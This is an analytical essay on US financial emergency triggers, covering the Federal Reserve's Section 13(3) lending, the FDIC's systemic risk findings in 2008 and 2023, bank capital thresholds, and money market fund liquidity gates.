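The economist Laurence Ball argues in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) that officials came up with this explanation afterwards. He found no sign that anyone checked that weekend whether Lehman had enough collateral for the loan it needed. He also points to Bernanke's testimony of September 23, which stressed that investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. That testimony concerned the consequences of letting the firm fail rather than a legal bar to lending, and Bernanke began to emphasise collateral only in October. Ball calculates from Lehman's accounts that it had ample collateral for a loan that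 would have avoided a disorderly collapse. He thinks officials refused because they feared the political reaction to another bailout and underestimated the damage Lehman's failure would do.

Bernanke responds in his memoir *The Courage to Act* (2015) that he and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson chose to be vague in September 2008 because they feared that admitting they had been unable to save Lehman would frighten investors further. Bernanke, Paulson and Geithner also say that Lehman's assets were worth much less than its books showed, and that it had no buyer to guarantee its obligations, as JPMorgan had done for Bear Stearns. They argue that a loan would have financed a run and left the Federal Reserve with the losses.

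This reply accounts for the change in the public explanation but not for the lack of an analysis from the time. Insolvency did not in itself rule out a loan in 2008, since Congress added that prohibition two years later. It mattered only because it made repayment less certain. However, Ball had years to value assets that officials had to judge in a weekend, when prices were falling and the best bidders had withdrawn. He makes a strong case that officials did not do the calculation, but it is harder to settle whether the loan would have been safe.

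The two sides agree that the trigger was met and disagree only about a condition on the loan, that it be "secured to the satisfaction" of the lender. That phrase leaves nearly as much to judgment as "exigent" does. AIG met the condition by pledging all its assets, two days after Lehman failed to meet it. If Ball is right, officials had decided to refuse Lehman for other reasons, and the collateral requirement gave them a respectable justification.

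### The pandemic programs

By 2020 the conditions were tighter. Congress had set limits in 2010, and the Federal Reserve's own regulation also required a premium interest rate to discourage borrowing once markets recovered (Meinert, 2015).

When COVID-19 disrupted markets in March 2020, the Board revived its commercial paper and primary dealer programs within days. In announcing the first, it cited strain in the commercial paper market as businesses and households faced the outbreak. It then went well beyond financial markets, with programs to support lending to corporations, municipalities and small and medium-sized businesses. No one had to amend the trigger to cover a disease. In one respect, the Board was also returning to the law's purpose in 1932, which Sastry concludes was to help ordinary businesses and individuals who could not get credit.

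These programs closed at different times in the same emergency because they differed in who would bear the losses. Congress had given the Treasury at least $454 billion to absorb losses, and several programs depended on that money. In late 2020 the Treasury Secretary asked for the unused part back, and Congress barred new lending that relied on it. The Main Street program for small and medium-sized businesses stopped buying loans on January 8, 2021, when American deaths from COVID-19 were near their highest. A program that financed lenders in the government's Paycheck Protection Program did not need the Treasury's money, and it kept lending until July 30.

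### The Bank Term Funding Program

The Board next used the power on March 12, 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. *Bank Regulation* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), summarises the memorandum in which Federal Reserve staff explained to the Board the legal conditions for the Bank Term Funding Program. GAO described the staff's reasoning but did not evaluate it.

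On unusual and exigent circumstances, the staff wrote that the run on Silicon Valley Bank had spread to Signature Bank, that depositors were leaving similar banks in large numbers, and that this was putting pressure on the deposit insurance fund. This is a better finding than most of those from 2008 because it describes events that had already happened and could be checked against other agencies' records.

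The other conditions took more ingenuity:

- **Security.** Banks could borrow for up to a year against Treasury and similar securities, which the Federal Reserve valued at face value. Rising interest rates had pushed the market price of many such bonds well below that. The staff relied on the low risk of default, on the right to pursue the borrower's other assets, and on $25 billion that the Treasury pledged against losses.
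- **No adequate credit elsewhere.** Several sizable banks had faced or were facing fatal runs. The staff added that Silicon Valley Bank had caused a panic by trying to raise capital, so other banks might not be able to try the same thing safely.
- **Solvency.** Only banks in generally sound condition could borrow, which usually meant that they met the regulators' capital standards.
- **Penalty rate.** The program charged a market benchmark for one-year money plus a tenth of a percentage point. The staff called this likely to be well above what banks paid on the deposits they were losing.
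- **Broad eligibility.** Any federally insured bank or credit union in sound condition could apply, as could American branches of foreign banks.

Whether a rate counts as a penalty depends on what it is compared with. A rate that looks high beside the cost of deposits, a cheap source of money, might look generous to a bank whose only alternative was to sell bonds at a loss. The solvency test likewise depended on capital figures that did not always reflect those losses. The 2010 conditions shaped the program, which was open to the whole industry and had Treasury approval, but staff could still meet each of them over a weekend. Banks owed about $74 billion under the program by April 19, 2023.

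No new use of Section 13(3) had been reported by the end of November 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Periodic Report* (2026), dated August 10, lists only programs from 2020 as outstanding. Banks and other lenders still owed $15.9 million under the Paycheck Protection program, and the Main Street vehicle had recognised about $2.1 billion in credit losses, though the Federal Reserve expected no losses itself. An emergency finding can thus leave the government holding loans for six years or more, long after the circumstances that justified it have passed.

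In July 2026 Kevin Warsh, the new chair, criticised past bailouts before Congress but did not rule out future ones (Williams, 2026, *Warsh doesn't want more bailouts, but won't commit to no bailouts*). As a governor in 2008, he had voted for every authorisation in the table above.

### Did the Board stretch the phrase?

Poole told Congress in 2012 that the Federal Reserve had abused its emergency powers. He compared "unusual and exigent circumstances" to the rule that lets a police officer enter a house without a warrant when a crime is under way inside, because there is no time to see a judge. By the same reasoning, the Federal Reserve may lend without asking Congress when a crisis breaks over a weekend, as with Bear Stearns and AIG. If there is time to ask, Poole argued, it should do so even if it expects Congress to refuse.

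Poole's main example under Section 13(3) is the commercial paper program, which the Board announced on October 7, 2008, about three weeks before it made the first loans. Congress had just passed the $700 billion rescue law roughly two weeks after the Treasury proposed it, so Poole saw no reason why it could not have considered this program too. His other example, the Federal Reserve's purchases of mortgage-backed securities, did not require a finding of "unusual and exigent circumstances." As the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Revising the Legal Framework for Non-Bank Emergency Lending* (2021) explains, the power to buy government-guaranteed securities for monetary policy does not come from Section 13(3).

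The memorandum Poole commissioned only partly supports him. The anonymous lawyer who wrote it looked for the meaning of "exigent" in dictionaries and cases from the period. A 1915 decision let a railway keep a telegraph operator at work beyond the legal nine hours because his replacement was unexpectedly unavailable, which fits Poole's idea of a sudden event. But in 1937 a court held that the Great Depression, which had by then lasted for years, was a "public exigency" that excused the government from advertising for bids. The lawyer concluded that a national economic crisis can create exigent circumstances, and added in a footnote that the law might require only a bare assertion by the Board. The lawyer thought the phrase most naturally described a loan to prevent the catastrophic failure of a corporation, which is the kind of rescue Congress prohibited in 2010.

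The Board's first use of the power also counts against Poole's view. The Board renewed its 1932 finding for four years while Congress was passing one banking law after another.

A common defence of broad wording is that nobody can foresee the next crisis. Long, in *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act*, adds that Congress may not act quickly when it comes. A list of triggers written in 1932 could not have included money market funds, which did not exist, and would probably not have included a pandemic. But Poole's objection is about who should decide once the first weekend is over. A deadline like Ackerman's, after which each program would lapse unless Congress approved it, would meet most of that objection without changing the phrase "unusual and exigent circumstances".

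### Attempts to reword it

The most prominent attempt to change the phrase was the Financial CHOICE Act, which the House passed in June 2017 and the Senate never took up. It would have required unusual and exigent circumstances "that pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". It would also have required the votes of nine Reserve Bank presidents and five members of the Board, and tightened the rules on collateral and solvency.

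The added words would have changed little that the bill's supporters disliked in past cases. The Board had cited danger to the financial system when it lent to Bear Stearns and AIG, and it could have done the same for the market programs of 2008 and the banks in 2023. The loan to the typewriter manufacturer would have been harder to justify, and perhaps so would the Main Street loans of 2020, since a wave of failures among small firms is an economic disaster before it threatens financial stability. The new finding would therefore have restricted loans to ordinary businesses more than rescues of large financial firms. The nine extra votes would probably have mattered more, because they would have brought in people who worked outside Washington and had not spent the weekend talking with the Treasury.

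A drafter who reuses the phrase "unusual and exigent circumstances" should expect officials to find that it is met whenever they want to act. The restraint should go into the conditions: who may borrow, against what security, with whose money at risk and for how long. The best evidence that the phrase itself has some restraining effect is that the Federal Reserve made no loans under the section for a long period before 2008. The wording may have discouraged requests before they reached a vote, and such cases leave few records.

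Tight conditions can also block lending in a real emergency. The Board's reading of "corporation" kept thousands of banks from borrowing under the section during the panic of 1933, and if Bernanke's account is right, the collateral requirement prevented a loan to Lehman in the worst week of the 2008 crisis. Long would reconsider the 2010 limits because the next emergency may begin at a single firm that the Federal Reserve can no longer help individually.

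## Making a finding of "serious adverse effects"

To make a finding under the systemic risk exception, officials have to predict the harm that the cheapest resolution would cause and how much the FDIC's action would reduce it. A finding of "unusual and exigent circumstances" can instead rest on events that have already happened.

### What has to be shown

Suppose a bank has failed and its uninsured depositors stand to lose part of their money. The Treasury Secretary has to compare the harm to the economy if they lose it with the harm if the FDIC protects them, and only one of the two will happen.

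The finding concerns only the extra damage from leaving uninsured depositors with losses, so harm that would occur anyway shouldn't count. When a bank fails, its shareholders lose their investment and depositors elsewhere become nervous, even if the FDIC repays every depositor in full. Officials can easily confuse the two kinds of harm, because a frightening day in the markets looks like evidence for the finding whatever caused it.

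The prediction also has four steps. Once uninsured depositors at one bank lose money, depositors at similar banks withdraw theirs, some of those banks fail, the survivors lend less, and the economy suffers. If officials are 80 percent sure of each step, given the one before, they should be only about 41 percent sure of the last. The statute gives no probability, but "would have" seems to require more than 41 percent. An official might sensibly act on a smaller chance of a very large disaster, but would then have to sign a finding that claims more certainty than the evidence supports.

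### The weekend of March 10, 2023

On Wednesday, March 8, Silvergate Bank, which had lost 68 percent of its deposits in the last quarter of 2022, announced that it would liquidate. The same day, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold to cover withdrawals. Its chief executive urged clients to "stay calm", but they withdrew their money faster. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday. The FDIC moved only the insured deposits to a temporary bank, so the uninsured depositors faced losses.

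That Friday, customers also withdrew about $25 billion from First Republic Bank, another Californian bank. This was roughly a seventh of its deposits at the end of December. Shares in Signature Bank of New York fell 23 percent.

Over the weekend, staff at the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, collected current withdrawal and cash figures from the banks they supervised. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), the review that the law requires after each finding, reports that Treasury staff also met asset managers and representatives of the venture capital industry. Silicon Valley Bank's deposits came mostly from businesses that venture capital had financed. The people Treasury met knew a good deal about which payrolls were at risk, but they also stood to benefit from a guarantee.

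Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen kept the White House informed through the weekend and met the President on Sunday afternoon. At 4:49 p.m. the FDIC's deputy general counsel signed the staff memorandum recommending the exception, and the general counsel signed two minutes later. In that memorandum, *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation* (Tetrick 2023), an FDIC deputy director told the board before it voted that the Federal Reserve expected to make a similar recommendation and that Yellen expected to accept it.

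Chairman Martin Gruenberg opened the board's meeting at 5:03. Two of the five members were attending for the first time. Staff described Signature and First Republic, both still "well capitalized" under the regulators' rules, and set out the case for the exception. Gruenberg asked for comments or questions, and nobody had any. The members approved the recommendation by voice vote, and the meeting ended at 5:17, according to the FDIC's transcript, *Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2023).

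The deliberation went beyond those fourteen minutes, because members had the papers beforehand and staff from several agencies had already commented on drafts. Still, the only change Gruenberg mentioned was to one word, "from a may to a will", and the transcript doesn't show which sentence it was in.

*Silicon Valley Bank* (Gruenberg 2023), the FDIC chairman's letter to Yellen, reports that his board's vote was unanimous. The Federal Reserve Board also voted unanimously. Yellen made separate findings for Silicon Valley Bank and for Signature, which New York's regulator closed that Sunday. The FDIC board had barred its staff from carrying out a transaction involving any of the banks without another two-thirds vote of the board.

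### The six bases

The FDIC and the Federal Reserve gave six reasons for their recommendations. The table combines GAO's account of these reasons with figures from the FDIC's memorandum and meeting.

| Basis | What officials had measured or heard | What they had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit outflows | Withdrawals reported by banks, including the $25 billion at First Republic | Whether losses for depositors at the failed banks would cause runs at others |
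| Liquidity pressure | Banks' cash, securities and uninsured deposits; their borrowing from the Federal Reserve; $620 billion of unrealised losses on securities across the industry at the end of 2022 | How long banks could go on meeting withdrawals |
| Reduced credit | Some banks were replacing deposits with more expensive funding | Whether banks would lend less, as in earlier crises |
| Corporate disruption | Which kinds of depositor were withdrawing; reports from companies and the press | How many businesses would miss payrolls or payments |
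| Reduced market confidence | Share prices, credit spreads and the cost of insuring against banks' default | Whether losses for depositors would make investors' fears worse |
| Broader economic harm | No separate data | Whether the other effects would weaken the economy, judging by theory and past experience |

Officials had good measurements of deposit outflows, liquidity pressure and market confidence. Their findings about reduced credit and broader economic harm were mainly judgments. Their finding about corporate disruption relied on both, since they knew that businesses held many of the deposits but not how long those businesses could manage without the money. Even the measurements covered only the present, so in every case officials had to judge how much worse a least-cost resolution would make things.

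The six bases also depend on one another. If depositors at other banks had kept their money there, there would have been little extra pressure on liquidity, and the expected fall in lending would mostly have disappeared. Because the bases form a single argument, a reviewer should concentrate on its first step, which is whether those depositors would withdraw their money.

The best evidence for that step came from individual banks. Tetrick reported that several banks with many uninsured depositors were struggling to meet withdrawals on Friday. Some could not borrow enough against their collateral, and losses on securities had cut others off from funding. He also cited a 2.6 percent fall in the industry's deposits over the previous year, the sharpest since at least 1974, but this is weak evidence of panic because he attributed it to tighter monetary policy. Regional bank shares had their worst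 week since 2009, which showed that investors were afraid but not that guaranteeing deposits would reassure them.

Tetrick did not estimate in the memorandum how much the uninsured depositors would lose, although the whole argument starts from their losses. The two failed banks held about $164 billion of uninsured deposits when they closed, and the FDIC now estimates that protecting them cost $16.7 billion, which implies an average loss of roughly 10 percent. Nobody knew the size of the loss on the Sunday, and the FDIC's estimate of the cost was as high as $19.2 billion in 2024. A loss of 10 percent could still cause a run, since a depositor who can move money in minutes has little reason to accept even a small chance of losing that much.

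Tetrick also left out the Federal Reserve's new lending program, which the authorities announced the same evening. Treasury staff had told Yellen that the program would help prevent wider runs on uninsured deposits. If so, it would have reduced the harm from a least-cost resolution, and officials should have asked whether the remaining harm was still serious. It may well have been, since loans against Treasury and similar securities would have given limited help to First Republic, whose main business was home loans.

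### Testing the finding afterwards

GAO published its full review in January 2025, 22 months after the finding. It compared financial indicators from before and after the weekend, using data from January 2022 to December 2023.

Most of them worsened after March 8 and settled by the end of the month. Banks outside the largest 25 lost deposits for two weeks and then began to recover. Their borrowing jumped and fell back, while borrowing by the largest banks stayed high. Regional bank shares stopped falling after March 13. Expected stock market volatility peaked that day at a lower level than several of its 2022 peaks. An index of 105 financial measures showed conditions tightening for about two weeks after the failures, but they stayed looser than their average since 1971.

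The cost of insuring against default by a group of similar regional banks fits less well. It kept rising until the end of March and stayed above its 2022 level for most of 2023. GAO took this to mean that the guarantee had not immediately restored confidence in those banks.

GAO concluded that the FDIC's actions "likely helped prevent further financial instability". It also acknowledged that nobody can know how the indicators would have moved without those actions, and that their effects can't be separated from those of the Federal Reserve's lending program, which started at the same time. GAO's conclusion is therefore based mostly on timing. The panic might have ended on its own, or the lending program might have been enough to stop it.

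Calm after a rescue is poor evidence that there was a serious threat. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a reviewer starts out 70 percent sure that a wave of failures was coming. The guarantee had an 80 percent chance of restoring calm if the wave was coming, and calm had a 95 percent chance of returning anyway if it wasn't. After seeing calm return, the reviewer should be 66 percent sure that the threat was real, slightly less than before. Mild indicators are also ambiguous, because officials would expect them after both a successful rescue and a needless one.

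A reviewer could learn more by comparing banks. If the guarantee stopped a run, the banks with the most uninsured deposits should have recovered the most once it was announced. Even this comparison would not show what would have happened without the guarantee, because the Federal Reserve's program also helped some of those banks, and depositors everywhere changed their expectations at the same time.

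The harm from acting is also hard to measure. GAO consulted 18 studies and four academics and found broad agreement that protecting all deposits can encourage banks to take more risk and depositors to watch them less. Few people had thought either failed bank was too big to fail, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so depositors at other mid-sized banks may now expect the same treatment. The FDIC recovered the cost from 110 banks with more than $5 billion each in uninsured deposits. In 2024 it and the Federal Reserve told certain large banks to write plans for their own failure without assuming the exception would be used.

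The deadlines in the housing law of July 2026 will bring future reviews forward. *Congress Passes 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (Haas, Aguggia and colleagues, 2026) gives the provision's effective date as January 7, 2027. Reviewers will be able to question officials while memories are fresh, but they will have fewer months of data and still won't be able to observe what would have happened if the officials had decided differently.

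### The findings of 2008 and 2009

The Congressional Research Service counts five uses of the exception in the financial crisis and one in 2023. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010) counts only three findings by the Treasury Secretary in the crisis. The authorities announced the other two uses, but the Secretary had made no finding for either.

| Action | Announced | Treasury finding | Reasons given | Outcome |
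|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share losses on $312 billion of Wachovia's assets | September 29, 2008 | At the same time | Expected withdrawals; losses for its creditors and foreign depositors; funds that held its debt | Wells Fargo bought the bank without FDIC help |
| Guarantee new debt and some deposits at all banks | October 14, 2008 | At the same time | Banks were reluctant to lend to one another; other countries were offering guarantees | Institutions raised more than $600 billion of guaranteed debt |
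| Share losses on about $300 billion of Citigroup's assets | November 23, 2008 | January 15, 2009 | Falling share price; expected withdrawals; its role in payment systems worldwide | The guarantee never paid out |
| Share losses on $118 billion of Bank of America's assets | January 16, 2009 | None | Expected market pressure | The bank paid $425 million to end the agreement |
| Guarantee financing for purchases of banks' troubled loans | March 23, 2009 | None by April 2010 | Banks needed to repair their balance sheets | It never went beyond a pilot |

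For Wachovia, officials had something close to a real example of the harm they feared. The FDIC had recently put Washington Mutual, a large savings institution, through a least-cost resolution, and its debtholders had suffered heavy losses. Officials expected that similar losses at Wachovia would frighten other banks' lenders. This was better evidence than theory, but it was a single case in markets already in turmoil.

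Officials were too pessimistic about private buyers. Wells Fargo had asked for FDIC help when it bid on September 28, but a few days later it offered to buy the whole company without that help. Perhaps the announced rescue gave Wachovia time to receive that offer. But the exception, unlike the orderly liquidation authority, did not require officials to consider whether a private alternative existed.

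The Federal Reserve tested one way in which a Citigroup failure could spread. It listed the banks with the largest direct exposures to Citigroup and estimated that the hardest-hit bank would lose about 2.6 percent of its core capital. A bank can survive a loss of that size, so the estimate weakened the argument that Citigroup's failure would directly bring down its creditors. The case for the finding then depended more on confidence, on disruption to payments, and on Citigroup's foreign deposits, which were more than $500 billion, compared with about $30 billion at Wachovia. The estimate is among the most useful parts of the record in these cases because a reviewer can check it and see which part of the argument it affects.

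The evidence for the guarantee of all banks was uneven. The gap between the rate banks charged one another and the rate on Treasury bills had passed four percentage points, compared with well under one in most earlier years. But FDIC officials told GAO that they were not tracking withdrawals of uninsured deposits and relied on anecdotal reports. In 2023 officials had much better evidence on withdrawals because they asked banks for current figures.

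Staff seem to have drafted the 2023 memorandum partly from the 2008 papers. In October 2008 the FDIC described the threat to the market for bank debt as a systemic problem endangering a significant number of institutions. Tetrick described the flight of deposits in nearly the same words, then recommended action against "the instability in the bank debt market", which he had hardly discussed. Reusing old text saves time in an emergency, but readers cannot tell which sentences reflect new thinking about the case.

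Announcements sometimes had their effect before officials made any finding. Citigroup's shares rose 58 percent on the Monday after the authorities announced its rescue, nearly two months before the Treasury Secretary signed the finding. Bank of America paid a termination fee in recognition that it had benefited from a guarantee that never took effect. GAO called such announcements de facto determinations. The duties to consult the President, notify Congress and document the reasons applied only to a formal finding, so officials could calm markets with an announcement without meeting any of those duties. GAO suggested that Congress require the Treasury to explain itself if it announces an action and then delays a finding or never makes one.

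### One bank or all banks

The October 2008 guarantee covered healthy banks, bank holding companies, and some of their affiliates. The dispute over whether it was lawful was mainly about two other phrases in the exception, rather than "serious adverse effects". The exception applied if following the least-cost rules "with respect to an insured depository institution" would cause those effects, and the FDIC could then "take other action or provide assistance under this section".

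A critic could read "an insured depository institution" to mean that officials must examine a particular bank and its problems. The agencies replied that in federal statutes the singular normally includes the plural. They also argued that the whole banking system was in trouble, and that waiting to help banks one by one as they failed would have made it worse. GAO found some support for their position. In 1991 Congress had been thinking of single banks too big to fail, but nothing in the debates ruled out a finding about the whole industry.

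The agencies had a weaker case that the exception let them help healthy banks and holding companies. Other parts of the law allowed the FDIC to assist an open bank only if the bank was in "troubled condition", and barred the FDIC from using the insurance fund to benefit a bank's affiliates. The agencies read "other action" and "assistance under this section" as separate powers, with the ordinary limits applying only to "assistance".

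GAO raised several objections. Congress had used "action" and "assistance" interchangeably elsewhere in the same section. The exception named two rules that it lifted, which suggests it left the others in force. The FDIC itself had said in 1992 that the "troubled condition" requirement still applied after a systemic risk finding, and it followed that requirement for Citigroup. The agencies' reading also removed any limit on the type of help, because anything the law did not allow as "assistance" would be lawful as "other action". It is hard to believe that Congress meant this in a law it passed to control the cost of bank rescues.

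The agencies also argued that a 2009 change in the law suggested Congress accepted aid to holding companies, because it let the FDIC recover losses from them as well as from banks and did not forbid the aid. They also asked for the deference that courts then gave to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a doctrine the Supreme Court has since abandoned. GAO gave both arguments some weight. It did not declare the program unlawful, and no court had ruled on the exception, so it asked Congress to clarify the law.

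Congress responded in 2010 by limiting the exception to banks in receivership and creating a separate authority for future debt guarantee programs. The Congressional Research Service notes that none of the five actions in the table involved a bank in receivership, so the exception would no longer allow any of them in the form officials proposed, however serious the expected harm.

The new limit affected First Republic in March 2023. The FDIC board voted on First Republic along with the two other banks, but authorised Gruenberg to send a recommendation only for banks going into receivership. First Republic stayed open that weekend, so the Treasury Secretary made no finding about it. Officials had wide discretion in judging "serious adverse effects" but almost none in deciding whether a bank was in receivership.

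### What a good record contains

Nobody will observe the harm that officials predicted, so a reviewer has to judge their reasoning as it stood on the day. A good record begins by tracing, step by step, how the harm would spread. In March 2023 staff could have started with First Republic, which had just lost about a seventh of its deposits in a day. About two-thirds of its remaining deposits were uninsured. Staff could have estimated how many more days the bank could meet withdrawals at that rate, first assuming that Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors lost a tenth of their money and then that they lost nothing. The difference between the two estimates would have been partly guesswork, but it is the effect that the law requires officials to assess.

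The record should give the source and time of the evidence for each step, because an examiner's figure from Saturday deserves more trust than a call from a worried investor. It should also separate the damage that the bank's failure had already done from the damage that depositor losses would add. Tetrick often combined the two, for example by citing the effects of the banks' "sudden failure" when arguing against a least-cost resolution.

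Officials should also say which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. In 2023 the FDIC could have paid uninsured depositors an advance on what it expected to recover from the banks' assets, which would have helped businesses meet their payrolls. It could have relied on the Federal Reserve's program alone. A guarantee limited to business payment accounts was also conceivable, since two months later the FDIC named extra insurance for such accounts as the most promising reform. It admitted, though, that these accounts are hard to distinguish from others. Each option may have been too slow or too weak. The FDIC redacted part of the board's discussion of how to resolve the banks, so staff may have compared some of these options there.

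The hardest part of making the finding is admitting uncertainty. Tetrick wrote that effects on lending and the economy "could" follow, but concluded that a least-cost resolution "would almost surely have major systemic effects". Officials have reasons to write this way, since a leaked admission of doubt might feed the panic, and a challenger could quote it to argue that the finding doesn't meet a statute that requires that harm "would" occur. Keeping the record confidential until the crisis has passed can manage the first risk. A drafter can reduce the second by requiring a substantial risk of serious harm instead of a prediction that harm will occur.

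Even then, officials should make some forecasts that later events can test. Staff predicted "a wave of bank failures" without the guarantee, but did not say which banks would fail or what would happen if the guarantee was given. First Republic failed on May 1, seven weeks after the guarantee. If staff had written on March 12 that they expected the guarantee to save First Republic, reviewers would have had at least one clear error to learn from.

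## Triggers set by numbers, and numbers joined to a standard

The 1991 act that introduced the "serious adverse effects" test also requires regulators to act against a bank once its capital falls below set levels. Securities regulators have set similar numerical triggers for money market funds and stock exchanges. Crises have tested all three kinds of trigger, and they often failed, though officials with discretion did no better in some of the same cases.

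### Bank capital

A bank's capital is roughly the value of its assets minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or the FDIC's insurance fund do. The act's system of "prompt corrective action" requires regulators to sort banks into five categories by capital and to take stricter measures as a bank falls into lower categories. In 2011 GAO set out the thresholds between categories that had applied during the financial crisis.

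| Category | Total capital, risk-based | Tier 1 capital, risk-based | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

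The risk-based ratios compare capital with assets weighted by riskiness, so a Treasury bond is counted at zero and an ordinary business loan at its full value. The leverage ratio compares capital with all assets, weighted equally. Tier 1 capital consists mainly of shareholders' equity. A bank must meet the minimums for all three ratios to stay in one of the top two categories, so a bank with plenty of risk-based capital but a leverage ratio of 3.5 percent is undercapitalized.

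An undercapitalized bank must produce a plan to restore its capital. Regulators must generally close a critically undercapitalized bank within 90 days. If the bank's assets are worth their book value, closing it while it still has equity of 2 percent leaves enough to repay every depositor, so the insurance fund loses nothing.

The financial crisis showed that this was far from true. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Some of that loss came from selling failed banks' loans in a slump, but its size also suggests that many banks had badly overstated the value of their assets.

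Another 25 banks failed without first falling into the lowest three categories. Their median loss was similar, at 29.1 percent. After GAO controlled for the banks' condition before they failed, those that had gone through prompt corrective action had losses 1 to 3 percentage points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The trigger missed few failures, flagging 270 out of 295, but nearly half of the banks it flagged had spent two quarters or less below the threshold when they failed.

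Capital lags because it falls only when a bank records a loss, and borrowers get into trouble well before that. In the first quarter of 2008, nonperforming loans, mostly loans on which borrowers had fallen behind, came to 4.5 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 1.25 percent at similar banks that survived. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010.

GAO also built a model from five ratios identified by researchers in the 1990s, covering capital, earnings, bad loans, easily sold securities and unstable funding. As of early 2008, the model put the average chance of failing within a year at 20 percent for the banks that would later fail without crossing a capital threshold, and at about 3 percent for healthy banks. This warning came much earlier than the one from capital levels, but the model's score would be an awkward trigger. If the estimates are accurate, four out of five banks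 with a score of 20 percent would survive the year, and regulators would have to intervene in all five to reach the one that would fail.

GAO's comparison of losses probably understates how much the capital lines helped, since it covers only banks that failed. FDIC officials said that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the lines, and a bank that survived for this reason doesn't appear in the comparison. Still, GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on something other than capital. The regulators considered the idea but had not adopted it by April 2023, when GAO reviewed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank.

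### Silicon Valley Bank's capital

By 2023 a bank needed Tier 1 capital of 8 percent, up from 6, to count as well capitalized, and it also had to meet a new ratio for common equity. Silicon Valley Bank easily met every requirement at the end of 2022, ten weeks before it failed. It reported Tier 1 capital of about 15 percent of risk-weighted assets, total capital of about 16 percent and a leverage ratio of about 8 percent.

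The bank had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low. As rates rose, the bonds it intended to hold to maturity lost about $15 billion in market value, almost as much as its parent company's equity. Accounting rules let the bank keep these bonds on its books at cost, so the loss did not reduce its capital. The risk weights did not capture the loss either, because they reflect the chance that a borrower will default, which was very low for the American government and its housing agencies.

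Besides lagging, the capital triggers also did not measure how quickly depositors could leave. On March 9 depositors withdrew $42 billion, roughly a quarter of the bank's deposits, and by the next morning they had asked for about $100 billion more. A capital ratio that included the loss on the bonds would have given an earlier warning, but it still would not have measured the risk of a fast run. The triggers had been built for banks that made bad loans, while this bank's main weaknesses were its bond losses and deposits that could leave quickly.

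Other numbers did look alarming. The bank's assets grew 198 percent between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks. Supervisors had also noticed some of its problems. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco downgraded the bank in June 2022 and began preparing an enforcement action in August, but had not finished it when the bank failed in March 2023.

In such cases, prompt corrective action lets regulators move a bank to a lower category than its capital ratios indicate if they find, after notice and a chance for a hearing, that it is in an unsafe and unsound condition. Yet Silicon Valley Bank stayed in the top category until it failed. Adding a general standard to a numerical trigger is of little use if officials wait for the number to be reached anyway.

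### Money market funds

Prime money market funds let investors withdraw cash on any day but hold mainly the short-term debt of companies and banks, which can be hard to sell in a crisis. After runs on prime funds in 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule in 2014, effective in 2016, that allowed these funds to restrict withdrawals. The trigger was a fall in a fund's weekly liquid assets, those it could turn into cash within a week, to below 30 percent of its total assets. The fund's board could then stop withdrawals for up to ten business days, charge a fee of up to 2 percent, or both.

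Two of the five commissioners voted against the rule. One of them, Kara Stein, warned that investors would rush to leave before a fund closed its gate.

An example shows why they might. Suppose a fund has $100 of assets, $35 of them liquid, and pays withdrawals from the liquid part. After it pays out R dollars, its liquid share is (35 − R)/(100 − R), which drops below 30 percent once R passes about $7.14. In the worst two weeks of March 2020, funds for institutional investors lost nearly 3 percent of their assets a day. At that pace, this fund would fall below 30 percent on the third day. An investor who expects others to withdraw therefore has a good reason to withdraw first, even if the fund's assets are sound.

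These prime funds lost about $96 billion, or 30 percent of their assets, between March 9 and March 20. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, compared each fund's daily flows with its liquid share two days earlier, the latest figure investors could see. In the month before the crisis, the liquid share made no difference to withdrawals. During the crisis, funds whose liquid share was 6.5 percentage points lower had extra withdrawals of 0.9 percent of assets a day, about a third of the average daily outflow. The effect was stronger closer to the line. For funds at or below 40 percent, the same difference came with extra withdrawals of about 2 percent of assets a day, a third more than for funds above 50 percent.

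Li and colleagues checked in several ways whether investors were simply avoiding funds that were short of cash. Funds also had to publish the share of assets they could turn into cash within a day. That share should matter even more to someone worried about getting paid tomorrow, but the rule attached no gate to it, and it had no significant effect on withdrawals. In 2008, when prime funds suffered a run of similar size but had no gates, withdrawals did not speed up as liquid assets approached 30 percent. The results also held when the researchers used only changes in liquidity from debts maturing on dates fixed in advance.

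This is good evidence that the threshold made the run worse, though it comes from two weeks of one crisis. Only one fund fell below 30 percent, and it imposed neither a gate nor a fee, so the estimates describe behaviour as funds approached the threshold, not what happens when they reach it. Daily publication of the liquid share may have added to the effect. Publication alone did not cause a run, since investors ignored the other published figure, but they would have found it harder to withdraw before a gate was imposed if it had been tied to a figure nobody could see.

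Fund managers also responded to the 30 percent threshold. They were meant to use the liquid assets to pay withdrawals, but the SEC later concluded that the threshold had made them less willing to do so, according to a passage quoted by Crane Data. Some probably sold less-liquid assets at poor prices instead, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses SEC Amendments to Rules Governing Money Market Funds* (2023) explains. Fund owners also bought assets from their own funds. Goldman Sachs bought $1.4 billion from one fund and $391 million from another, and Bank of New York Mellon bought almost $2.2 billion from one of its funds. The Cato Institute's *Recent Trouble among Money Market Mutual Funds* attributes these purchases to the wish to stay above 30 percent.

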